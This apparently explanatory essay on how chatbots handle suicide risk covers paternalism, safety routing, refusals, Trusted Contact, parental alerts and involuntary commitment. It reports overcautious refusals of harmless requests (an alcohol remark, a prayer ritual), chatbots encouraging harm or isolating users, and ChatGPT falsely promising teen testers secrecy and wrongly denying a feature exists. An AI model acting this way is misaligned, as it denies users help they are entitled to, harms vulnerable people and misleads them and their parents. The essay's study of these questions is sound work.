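The user with the cover letter can answer the better check-in, correct it or ignore it. With safety routing, the company switches the model and the conversation continues, so the user has no such chance to respond. How much control a chatbot should leave to its user is a moral question and also a practical one, because people who feel managed may stop confiding in the chatbot or move to another.

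### Checking a choice or overriding it

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to do anything. But he thought a stranger could pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because the person does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge was only risky, Mill thought the stranger should give a warning and let the person decide, unless they were a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

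Joel Feinberg developed this distinction in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism permits interfering with a person's dangerous choice only when the choice isn't really voluntary, or temporarily to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism permits overriding a choice that a competent adult has made freely and knowing the facts. Feinberg defended soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism. He also argued that a choice needs to be more fully voluntary when the possible harm is graver and harder to reverse, which makes suicide the most demanding case.

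A direct question about suicide fits soft paternalism well because it delays the user by a few seconds and lets them say that the chatbot has misunderstood. Feinberg's argument gives less support to switching the user to another model without asking, since the switch does not help establish whether they chose the first model freely. Still, the switch is a small interference, because the user can write whatever they like and nobody is sent to their home.

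Crisis makes the distinction hard to apply because it can impair judgment, at least for a while. Someone who wants to die tonight may not want to next week, and Mill's exception for people too agitated to think seems to describe them. But a chatbot can't tell which users are in that state. If each flag is 12% likely to be right, about 12 of every 100 flagged users are at risk. Suppose distress has impaired the judgment of half of those 12, and the other 88 are thinking normally. A response that takes a choice away from all 100 then takes it from about 94 people who were capable of making it.

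Impairment also affects some decisions more than others. A person who is in no state to decide whether to live may still know that they would rather text than phone, or that their brother is the wrong person to involve.

The main argument for stronger intervention is that a death is irreversible, whereas a company can apologize for switching models needlessly. The person may also want the intervention. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 66% of the people with suicidal thoughts in the past year said staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was a very or extremely important goal. People at higher risk also reported worse behavior from chatbots. Two-thirds of those with active suicidal thoughts said an AI had encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to people or reinforced an ungrounded belief, compared with 44% of the others. If such a user keeps their favorite model,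 it may be one that agrees with them too readily.

Overriding users can lead to false alarms, and it can also make people less willing to disclose suicidal thoughts later. A clinician interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* described clients who felt betrayed when she had to act on their suicidal intent and said they would tell her nothing next time. She could hope to repair the relationship, but she doubted that an AI could. If users stop disclosing these thoughts, a chatbot also loses most of the evidence it uses to detect risk. A company that overrides its users may also be protecting itself from a lawsuit, whereas the stranger in Mill's example gains nothing by grabbing someone about to cross an unsafe bridge.

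These arguments mostly apply to different people. Firm intervention is easy to defend when someone describes a suicide plan for tonight, but not when they have only mentioned feeling low.

### Reactance to a machine's advice

Even a justified intervention can fail if it provokes reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is taking away their freedom to choose. A user who reads "Please call 988 immediately" may become less willing to call because they want to make the decision themselves.

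Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested how a chatbot's wording affects this feeling. They asked 158 people in the United States to imagine planning to do something against advice, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Participants told a chatbot their plan, and it tried to change their minds in one of three styles. In the direct style, the chatbot told them what they should and should not do. In the polite style, it asked whether they had considered something else, sometimes adding that it respected their choice. In the third style, it let a blunt opinion slip out, then corrected itself.

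On a seven-point scale, people rated the threat to their freedom at 2.75 for the direct messages and 2.00 for the polite ones. They also felt angrier at the direct messages (2.45, compared with 1.73) and found them less persuasive (2.62, compared with 3.44). The version with the slips surprised people but seemed about as threatening as the direct one, so a crisis chatbot has little reason to copy the slips.

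These ratings are fairly low, so most participants did not feel very threatened by a chatbot that told them to skip a burger. They were also playing a role, and the researchers measured their reactions and intentions, not what they ate. Ordering someone not to kill themselves might provoke much stronger resistance, or it might steady a person too overwhelmed to weigh options. The experiment can't show which, because nobody in it was in distress.

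Cox and colleagues also describe an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual in which some people received a direct request followed by a reminder that they were free to refuse. This seemed less threatening, and got more compliance, than a direct request alone or a polite one. A check-in could include a similar reminder, such as "You don't have to call anyone," as long as it doesn't imply that the company will never alert a relative.

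The evidence is mixed on whether a more human manner would help. In a study of dietary advice, Ghazali and others found that people showed more reactance to commands shown as text on a screen than to commands from a robot that used non-verbal cues. But Roubroeks and others found that a more socially expressive machine provoked more reactance when it gave advice about sustainability, particularly if its language was controlling. Meinhardt and others found that prompts to cut down on social media also provoked reactance when people thought the prompts were inappropriate to what they were doing. A novelist would see a check-in triggered by a false alarm the same way.

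### The dispute over safety routing

The best-known fight over control of a chatbot began on August 7, 2025, a month before safety routing started, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most accounts. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it as an option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from those first days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many objected to losing the choice as well as the model. One user said OpenAI had acted "like a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". Lai concludes that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights, though the analysis shows only that the two kinds of language tended to occur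 together. The posts came from just 381 accounts and predate safety routing, but they show that some users were already calling OpenAI paternalistic when it announced the next change.

That announcement came on September 2. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and OpenAI said they applied safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. The company disclosed the plan in advance, but in a blog post, which is easy to miss.

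By late September, users had noticed ChatGPT changing models mid-conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on X that OpenAI was testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics". The news site The Decoder pointed out that that category was much broader than acute distress. According to Beebom's *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back*, Tibor Blaho, who reverse-engineers AI products, found that subjects such as sadness, depression and loneliness triggered the switch. People often bring these subjects to chatbots, and most who do are not in crisis.

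Users objected that the routing was secret, that they couldn't turn it off, and that ChatGPT ignored the choice of model they were paying for. One user quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* called the model menu "basically UI theater". Nield compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on and no children in the house. Others complained of false alarms. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, someone reported that an imaginary scenario about company politics had made ChatGPT switch models.

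We can't tell from such complaints how many users minded. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reported that many experts and users welcomed the new safety features, while others thought OpenAI was treating adults like children.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Turley replied that the router worked message by message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. This only partly answered the complaint about secrecy, because a user had to suspect a switch before thinking to ask. Turley also compared the router to the way ChatGPT already passed hard questions to reasoning models. Someone who asks a hard question probably wants the better answer, but many of these users had picked GPT-4o for its manner, which the switch took away.

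OpenAI published a stronger defense in October. Clinicians compared replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the latest GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. For conversations about emotional reliance on AI, the reduction was 42%. If a user's chosen model handles a suicidal conversation that much worse, respecting the choice carries a real risk. However, OpenAI selected those conversations for their difficulty, so the results are weak evidence of whether a lonely user who wants to chat needs a different model.

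OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on October 3, 2025, the company updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, and began sending it most conversations with distressed users instead of sending them to a reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that on December 11 OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, to reasoning models. The change also ended the routing of distressed users on those plans, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. An unnamed source told *WIRED* that the slow reasoning models had reduced ChatGPT's daily users. OpenAI justified dropping the safety function by saying that the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, did better on safety tests.

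At that point, the router still applied to paying Plus and Pro subscribers, who had complained most about losing a choice they paid for. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice, so the router could no longer switch users away from that model.

The #keep4o protest continued after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) draws on 61,846 original #keep4o posts published between August 2025 and March 2026, and finds that the complaints went well beyond access to the model. People also objected to changes in how it behaved while it was still available and to how OpenAI managed its replacement. It did not help that an OpenAI employee wrote on X in November 2025 of hoping that GPT-4o "dies soon". The hashtag mostly attracted people who wanted to keep the model, so neither Wu's study nor Lai's can show what typical users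 thought.

OpenAI could have addressed much of the criticism by adding a line under each switched reply that named the model and explained the switch. Improving the default model, as OpenAI later did, is better where it works, because a company doesn't need to override a user's choice between two equally safe models.

### How refusals feel to someone in distress

People were objecting to abrupt scripts before safety routing existed. Varadarajan and colleagues cite interviews by Siddals and others (2024) in which some people preferred generative chatbots to earlier mental health apps, whose scripted exchanges felt less flexible and less personal. A stock safety message in the middle of a conversation brings back the kind of exchange those people disliked.

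*Beyond the Single Turn* examines these moments through a survey of 32 people who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, followed by interviews with six of the users and ten of the professionals. It counts gentler replies that steer the conversation elsewhere as refusals, along with flat ones such as "I can't help with that."

Several users said the chatbot had misread them. One mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt infantilized and began to wonder what the chatbot would do with what he had told it. Another was thinking about how to use a prayer in a ritual when the chatbot replied, "I can't break curses for you." Neither was in crisis, but both felt that the chatbot was no longer on their side.

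One experienced user preferred blunt refusals to soft ones, despite having felt shame the first time a blunt one appeared. The user found soft refusals harder to recognize, whereas a blunt refusal at least made it clear that a rule had been triggered. This is some evidence against silent routing, which hides the rule more than a soft refusal does.

The professionals mostly supported referring people to human care because they thought a chatbot's replies were too unpredictable for a crisis. But they also saw a danger in referrals. One said that just giving people a crisis number could make them feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". Another thought a hopeless person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

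Some users came to accept being referred elsewhere, but the same referral was useful to one participant and almost worthless to another. The first had felt he was losing a friend when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject, but later decided it had been right to send him for help. He also lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center. The second avoided the 988 line because she felt its staff had invaded her privacy by checking her location, and she feared that an unnecessary call would bring the police.

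The survey results are less bleak than the interviews. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as neutral, professionals rated a set of refusals at 4.07 on average and users rated them at 3.64. Both groups together expected the long-term effect (4.07) to be better than the short-term one (3.49). The examples came mainly from news reports and Reddit, where bad experiences are overrepresented, and only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves when seeking support. The figures don't show that refusals usually do harm, but they suggest that the first few minutes are the worst part, and designers can improve those minutes.

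Participants suggested that a chatbot should check what someone means before refusing, and should present the refusal as its own limitation rather than the user's offense. One liked an app that said it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". That is kind, but it may be untrue if the company has forbidden the topic. A "listening mode" is more promising. The chatbot would explain that its replies will now be more limited, and the user could keep writing.

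One professional proposed asking users which of two crisis services they would be more likely to use, because making even a small choice reminds people that they are able to choose. Another suggested that a chatbot could ask users whom they had called, which relies on their wish not to disappoint it. This might work on some people, but it exploits an attachment that companies say they want to discourage, and anyone who noticed the pressure would have good reason to resist it.

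### Controls for adults

Telling the user why the chatbot checked in is the easiest control to provide. The better reply to the cover letter does this by mentioning what the user wrote. *Platformer*, a technology newsletter, argued after the GPT-5 launch that AI companies should give users control and, where they can't, offer transparency instead (*Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). But an explanation can show someone who wants to avoid attention which words to leave out. It can also be wrong if a separate classifier flagged the conversation and the model writing the explanation doesn't have access to the reason. In that case, the chatbot should say only that a safety system has responded to the conversation.

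Making a check-in easy to dismiss is riskier when the danger is real. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) measures persistence as the number of refusals, up to ten, after which a chatbot still recommends outside help. It also assesses whether chatbots follow principles drawn partly from clinical guidelines and suicide-prevention training, such as asking what is keeping the user from getting help and persisting more when the disclosure is more severe. By those principles, a chatbot does badly if a user describes a suicide plan and it drops the subject at the first "no". One click should therefore close a card or a screen, but it should not stop the chatbot from discussing what the user wrote.

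A frequency setting would let people decide how readily the chatbot asks, much as Lumière's slider did for office help. Each setting would in effect change the cost of a needless question and leave the benefit of a correct one at 20:

| Setting | Cost of a needless question | Ask above | Flag that is 12% likely to be right | Flag that is 71% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask me more | 0.3 | 1.5% | Ask | Ask |
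| Default | 1 | 4.8% | Ask | Ask |
| Ask me less | 3 | 13.0% | Stay silent | Ask |

The lowest setting removes the weak check-ins and keeps the strong ones, which is a good reason to offer a slider instead of an off switch. But if a tenth of the million users in the earlier 12% example chose "Ask me less", about 1,000 people a week would avoid a needless question, while 135 people at risk would not get one they might have needed. The 135 would double if people at risk were twice as likely to choose the setting, which is plausible because the survey respondents at highest risk were the least keen on being referred to outside help.

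Preferences set in advance deal with impaired judgment more directly. A person can write a psychiatric advance directive while well, saying what treatment they would want if they later became too ill to decide. A chatbot could ask users, when they are not in crisis, whether they would rather see a text line or a phone number, which suggestions to leave out, and what has helped before. The participant who avoided 988 could have recorded that preference. She also has a disability and was distressed by advice to take a walk outside. A saved note might have prevented that suggestion. Users could also name a person to alert, though that needs more careful consent.

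None of the evidence cited here tests advance preferences in a chatbot. If someone in crisis rejects what they asked for when they were well, it isn't obvious which wish should count. Feinberg's test favors the earlier wish if distress has made the later one less than voluntary, but people also change their minds for good reasons. A chatbot also can't verify that people are well when they fill in the form. As a partial safeguard, it could apply requests for more help immediately and delay requests for less help by a day. Few people would probably use the form, since users rarely change settings.

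ChatGPT already gives adults some of this control. They can add a Trusted Contact and adjust a setting called "Reduce sensitive content", according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. None of the OpenAI documents cited here describes a setting for how often ChatGPT checks in, or a way to turn off safety routing or the summaries it carries between chats.

Some protections should stay on even if the user wants them off. A refusal to explain methods of suicide would be useless if anyone could disable it, and California and New York require referrals whatever the user prefers. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, has a top level of rules that no instruction in a conversation can override. Such rules limit autonomy the most, because they apply to competent adults and novelists as well as people in danger. They can also drive users to other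 chatbots, as when one user in the refusal study moved from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini. So a company should keep the list of fixed protections short, publish it, and be able to explain why each one can't be a default that adults may change. It could justify fixed safety routing for someone who describes a plan, but probably not for someone who is only sad.

### Why minors are different

Mill excluded children from his argument for leaving people alone, and even strict opponents of paternalism accept that adults may overrule a child for the child's own safety. A teenager's default settings can therefore be more protective and harder to loosen. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec. Under these principles, the model should favor early intervention when there is a credible risk, encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults, and refuse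 to help conceal harm. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also control some features, including ChatGPT's memory.

A company has to identify minors before it can apply different rules to them. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes a model that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the under-18 experience and offers adults a way to verify their age. This repeats the problem of false alarms, since an adult misclassified as a teenager loses control over the chatbot until they verify their age. The error is easier to accept than most because the person only has to correct it once, but some adults will not want to give proof of age to a chatbot they use for private conversations.

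Taking choices away from teenagers is also hard to justify if the protections don't work. OpenAI announced a separate product, ChatGPT for Teens, in August 2026. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. Some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual roleplay. But the testers received no parental alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen linked accounts.

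Teenagers still have some claim to control. A 17-year-old may understand their own situation as well as many adults understand theirs, and can usually say which kind of help they would accept. The chatbot should therefore explain its reasons and ask what they prefer, even when they can't refuse a protection. Legally, however, the change at 18 is abrupt. ChatGPT then unlinks the parent's account, notifies both parent and user, and restores the link only if the user agrees.

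## Deciding whether to tell another person

An adult whose parents no longer receive alerts may still want somebody to know if things get bad. But the user can't take back a message that a sister has already read, whereas they can close a helpline card or correct a clumsy question. The earlier worked example therefore set a much higher threshold for alerting someone than for asking the user a question, and lowered the alerting threshold if the user had agreed in advance. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature is one way to get that agreement.

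### How Trusted Contact works

The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings, giving an email address and preferably a phone number as well. OpenAI sends that person an invitation explaining the role, and the feature stays inactive unless they accept within a week. If they decline or don't reply, the user can name somebody else. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the feature works only on personal accounts, so an employee can't set it up in a company's shared workspace.

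Either person can end the arrangement. When a user removes a contact, OpenAI sends the contact a brief notice. The notice is fair to the contact, but it may make a user hesitate to remove a former partner.

Once the contact has accepted, software looks for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern. If it finds any, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to begin. OpenAI promises on its help page that no one will review a conversation for this purpose unless the user has seen the notice.

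The user gets the notice before reviewers read the conversation, so the reviewers can spare the contact a false alarm but not the user. A novelist with a Trusted Contact could learn in the middle of a chapter that a stranger may read the draft and a friend may hear about it. Keeping the process secret from the user would be worse, and the notice gives someone who really is in danger a chance to contact the friend themselves. But OpenAI's description of the process doesn't mention any way for the user to explain the conversation to the reviewers. Adding one would be easy, although someone trying to avoid help could also claim to be writing a novel.

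A small team of trained people then decides whether the danger seems serious. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. If the team thinks the danger is serious, the contact receives an email, text, WhatsApp message or ChatGPT notification. The message says that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks the contact to check in. It includes no part of the conversation.

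The contact therefore can't tell whether the user described a plan for tonight or a feeling that comes and goes. They have to ask, and OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* suggests questions, including direct ones about suicide. It says contacts are not responsible for keeping the person safe, and that they should call emergency services if the person has a plan or can't stay safe. If they can't reach the user, they can consider trying another trusted person. So when a user agrees to tell one friend, that friend may also tell someone else or the police.

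A transcript of the chat would help the contact judge the urgency, but it could also reveal an affair, a diagnosis or a complaint about the contact. An apparently untested compromise would be to let users write a line for the alert while they are well, such as "Please come over, I won't answer the phone."

### Who has a contact

Trusted Contact can't help anyone who hasn't set it up. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), reporter Rhitu Chatterjee tried to find out how ChatGPT tells people about the feature. Chatterjee, an editor and several other users they asked had never received a prompt about it. A colleague, Megan Lim, then opened a new account. ChatGPT invited Lim to choose a voice but did not mention the feature. When Lim asked about it, the chatbot replied that it saw no such feature and suggested that Lim might be thinking of another app.

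OpenAI told NPR that the feature was not yet available in voice mode, which Lim had been using. It also said there had been "good adoption" but gave no numbers. None of the OpenAI documents cited here reports the number of alerts sent or the share that turned out to be needed.

Enrollment could easily matter more than the detector's accuracy. In the earlier example with a million users, 1,215 correct flags and about 499 false ones remained after human review. Suppose that 5% of those users had an active contact. ChatGPT would send about 61 correct alerts and 25 false ones a week. A detector that missed nobody would add only seven correct alerts, while doubling enrollment would add about 61 correct alerts and 25 false ones.

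This assumes that people at risk enroll as often as everyone else. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, found some demand for the feature in focus groups with people who had survived suicide attempts or were struggling with suicidal thoughts. They wanted to choose somebody while they were thinking clearly. But these people were already in peer support groups. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant to enroll, again because they feel like a burden.

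OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest the feature when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and significant distress. This is late to ask, because the contact has a week to accept and a person in that state has to pick the right friend and explain why. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, would prefer that OpenAI offer it to all users before any emergency. A skippable screen at sign-up would do that, and people are used to naming an emergency contact at a doctor's office.

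### Alerts to parents

For teenagers, the other person is a parent, and agreement works differently. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), either the parent or the teenager can invite the other to link accounts, and both must agree. Alerts to the parent are then on unless the parent opts out. A teenager who no longer wants them can unlink the account, but OpenAI tells the parent.

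Trained people review these flags too. OpenAI accepted from the start that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, and wrote that "it's better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. The announcement doesn't mention notifying the teenager before the alert goes out, whereas an adult with a Trusted Contact is notified first. Under California's Adam's Law, operators that choose to notify a parent will also have to tell the child.

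From July 2026, OpenAI also alerts parents with linked accounts to violations of its policies on violence, according to *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026). When the parental controls launched, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported that alerts would probably arrive hours after a worrying conversation. OpenAI now commits to sending them in under an hour.

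The best public test suggests that many alerts never reach parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, sent ChatGPT 450 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of them warranted a crisis resource. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), parents would have received two alerts, and continuing the sensitive conversations triggered no more.

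Two in 450 should not be read as a detection rate, because some prompts warrant a helpline number but not a message to a parent, and one alert can cover many prompts from the same teenager. The lack of alerts on the newly linked accounts described earlier is harder to excuse, since some of those conversations lasted up to an hour. If each account had an independent 25% chance of producing an alert, there would be only about a 3% chance that none of a dozen accounts produced one.

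OpenAI disputes the findings. It says that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched, and that linking accounts can take several hours while it checks that the adult is the parent. Those checks are sensible, since an alert sent to the wrong adult could be dangerous. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for more than three hours. "Several hours" might be longer than that, so the delay could explain part of the lack of alerts, but in the meantime a parent may wrongly think the alerts are working.

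ChatGPT also assured testers posing as teenagers that it would not tell anyone about their conversations. That promise is false on an account linked to a parent's. A teenager who believed it and then found out that a parent had been alerted would have good reason to stop confiding in both the chatbot and the parent.

A parent can also be the wrong person to tell. Trusted Contact lets an adult avoid a hostile relative by choosing somebody else, but a teenager with a linked parent has no such choice. To apply the exception in Adam's Law for children at risk of serious harm, reviewers would have to recognize from the conversation that home is part of the danger, and they may have only an hour.

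### Three earlier systems

In October 2014, the British helpline charity Samaritans released Radar, a free tool that scanned Twitter for words and phrases suggesting that someone was struggling to cope. People signed up to monitor accounts they followed. When Radar found a worrying tweet, it emailed the subscriber a link and guidance on offering support. Samaritans wanted to give friends a second chance to see a post they might have missed.

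The people who wrote the tweets had not agreed to this, and Radar did not notify them. They could ask Samaritans to exclude them, according to ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash*, but only if they had heard of Radar. Users with mental health problems objected that Radar would make people censor themselves and would help bullies find vulnerable people. Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days, apologized a week later and closed it permanently in March 2015.

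In a letter to the charity that December, reproduced in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), Britain's data protection regulator rejected the charity's argument that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. The regulator said that linking a tweet to an email from Samaritans changed how people would perceive the tweet, especially if the writer was not in distress. Media reports suggested that only 4% of the alerts were genuine, which would mean 24 false alarms for each correct one. The regulator concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with the law, though it knew of no complaint showing that anyone had suffered harm during those few days.

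Samaritans had spent a year developing Radar with help from academic linguists, and had tested it on many people. But most of the testers had some connection to the project and many wanted it to succeed, so they had little reason to ask how it would feel to be monitored by it.

Facebook also began monitoring people without asking them individually, and its system lasted. In 2017 it started using software to look for signs of suicide risk in posts and live videos. Employees reviewed what the software flagged and could show the person ways to get support or, if the danger seemed immediate, ask local emergency services to check on them. Users could not opt out, though Facebook did not use the system in the European Union, where data protection rules are stricter. In November 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that first responders had reached about 3,500 people this way in a year.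 That figure doesn't show how many of the visits were needed or what happened afterward.

Two differences from Radar probably helped Facebook. A reviewer read each post before any alert went out, and the alert went to emergency services instead of to any follower who had signed up, so a bully could not use it. Facebook's version was also much less visible. Radar's critics could see exactly how it worked and organize against it within days, whereas most Facebook users would never notice that software had scanned their posts. The survival of Facebook's version is therefore weak evidence that people accepted it.

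Students have even less choice. Thousands of American school districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to monitor what students write on school accounts and devices. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, drew on records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

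A third of alerts being worth attention is not bad compared with the detectors discussed earlier. But the alerts covered nudity and violence as well as suicide, so the figure is weak evidence about suicide alerts alone. Officials in Lawrence also say that the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle's own claim to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023 is harder to credit. The digital rights group EFF calls the figure shaky because Gaggle designed the measure itself.

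The harm a mistake caused depended mostly on what the adults did next. Gaggle flagged photographs by members of a Lawrence art class as nudity and automatically deleted them, and students could prove the error only if they had kept copies elsewhere. The district later adjusted the settings. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old made an offensive joke about killing people in a chat with friends, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment". The case involved a threat to others, which Tennessee law requires schools to report, but it shows that a company has little control over what happens after it sends an alert.

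Alerts can also end in forced psychiatric care. In Polk County, Florida, Lurye found, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 cases, about one alert in seven, led to involuntary hospitalization under a state law known as the Baker Act. The figures don't show how many of those children were safer as a result. Several current and former students in Lawrence have sued their district over the monitoring. They allege that it searches everyone's writing without suspecting anyone in particular, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*.

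### Sending the police

If an adult has told a chatbot about a plan and has no Trusted Contact, emergency services may be the only people the company could alert. OpenAI has so far decided against alerting them. In August 2025 it wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company will notify law enforcement only of an imminent and credible risk to others. When users themselves are at risk, ChatGPT directs them to crisis services, or to emergency help in the most serious cases, and OpenAI may notify a linked parent.

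Teenagers may be an exception. When OpenAI launched parental controls, it said it was still working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent.

The policy on violence has come under heavy pressure. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account belonging to the person who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but it did not tell the police. It explained in a letter to a Canadian minister that it had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" its threshold required. In the third quarter of 2026, it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI gave no earlier figure, so outsiders cannot tell how fast referrals are rising. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027.

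If a user dies by suicide and the company could have reported the risk, the death may create similar pressure to call the police about self-harm. There is a good moral reason to treat self-harm differently from a threatened shooting, since a potential shooting victim has not agreed to take any risk. There is also evidence that forced care can harm the people it is meant to protect.

In Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy studied involuntary commitment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When others brought a person to hospital for possible commitment, a doctor had to decide whether that person was dangerous enough to keep. Each case went to the next available doctor, so the assignment was close to random. Some doctors hospitalized about 64% of the people they evaluated, and others about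 93%. The researchers could therefore compare similar patients whose doctors were more or less likely to hospitalize them.

The method measures the effect only on patients doctors would disagree about hospitalizing, roughly 43% of those evaluated. In that group, hospitalization raised the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from 1.1%. It raised the risk of being charged with a violent crime by 2.6 points, from 3.3%. Patients' earnings fell, and more of them used a homeless shelter for the first time. They were not significantly more likely to take their medication or attend outpatient care. The researchers think the harm from losing work and housing outweighed the benefit of treatment.

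The writer Freddie deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, objects that the hospitalized patients may have been more seriously ill and that the sample was too small for an outcome as rare as death. The first objection would be decisive if the researchers had simply compared patients who were hospitalized with patients who were not. They compared doctors instead, which weakens the objection, provided that patients were assigned to doctors by chance and that the stricter doctors did not treat them differently in other ways. The second objection is stronger. The researchers admit that they had too few cases to examine subgroups and that the effects almost certainly vary from place to place.

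The finding also doesn't apply to the clearest emergencies, because nearly every doctor would have hospitalized those patients. Hospital care may well save some of them. The researchers cite evidence that most people who die by suicide decide to act only shortly beforehand, so a few supervised hours could matter. But many of a chatbot company's uncertain cases would probably be ones that doctors disagree about, or milder ones, and its reviewers would have only text to judge from. A company facing lawsuits over suicides also fears liability, which MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* (2025) reports often influences doctors' decisions in such cases.

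Better evidence may come slowly. *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes ethical and practical obstacles to randomized trials and other usual kinds of research, and calls for systematic data collection instead.

Crisis lines are more restrained. The messages in the Koko trial told users that fewer than 1% of calls bring the police. A counselor can ask follow-up questions and agree on a safety plan with the caller, so a police visit is a last resort. But the 1% figure covers all calls, including many from people in no immediate danger, and it doesn't show how people fared after an unwanted visit. No study cited here compares people who got such a visit with similar callers who didn't. Even a small chance of a visit can put people off calling, as it did one woman in the refusal study.

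### When only the chatbot knew

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving she had used the word "depression". But she had told only ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist called Harry, that she was suicidal, and not her parents, her best friend or her human therapist. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of these conversations on her laptop months after her death.

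Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. This is a stronger charge than saying it failed to pass on a warning. If confiding in ChatGPT gave Rottenberg enough relief to keep hiding how bad things were, then the availability and discretion that attract so many people in distress helped to isolate her. The family chose not to sue, and Reiley now campaigns for the industry to change.

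ChatGPT recommended 988 to Rottenberg, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Wilcox told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care. The earlier evidence on referrals also suggests that giving someone a phone number is often not enough.

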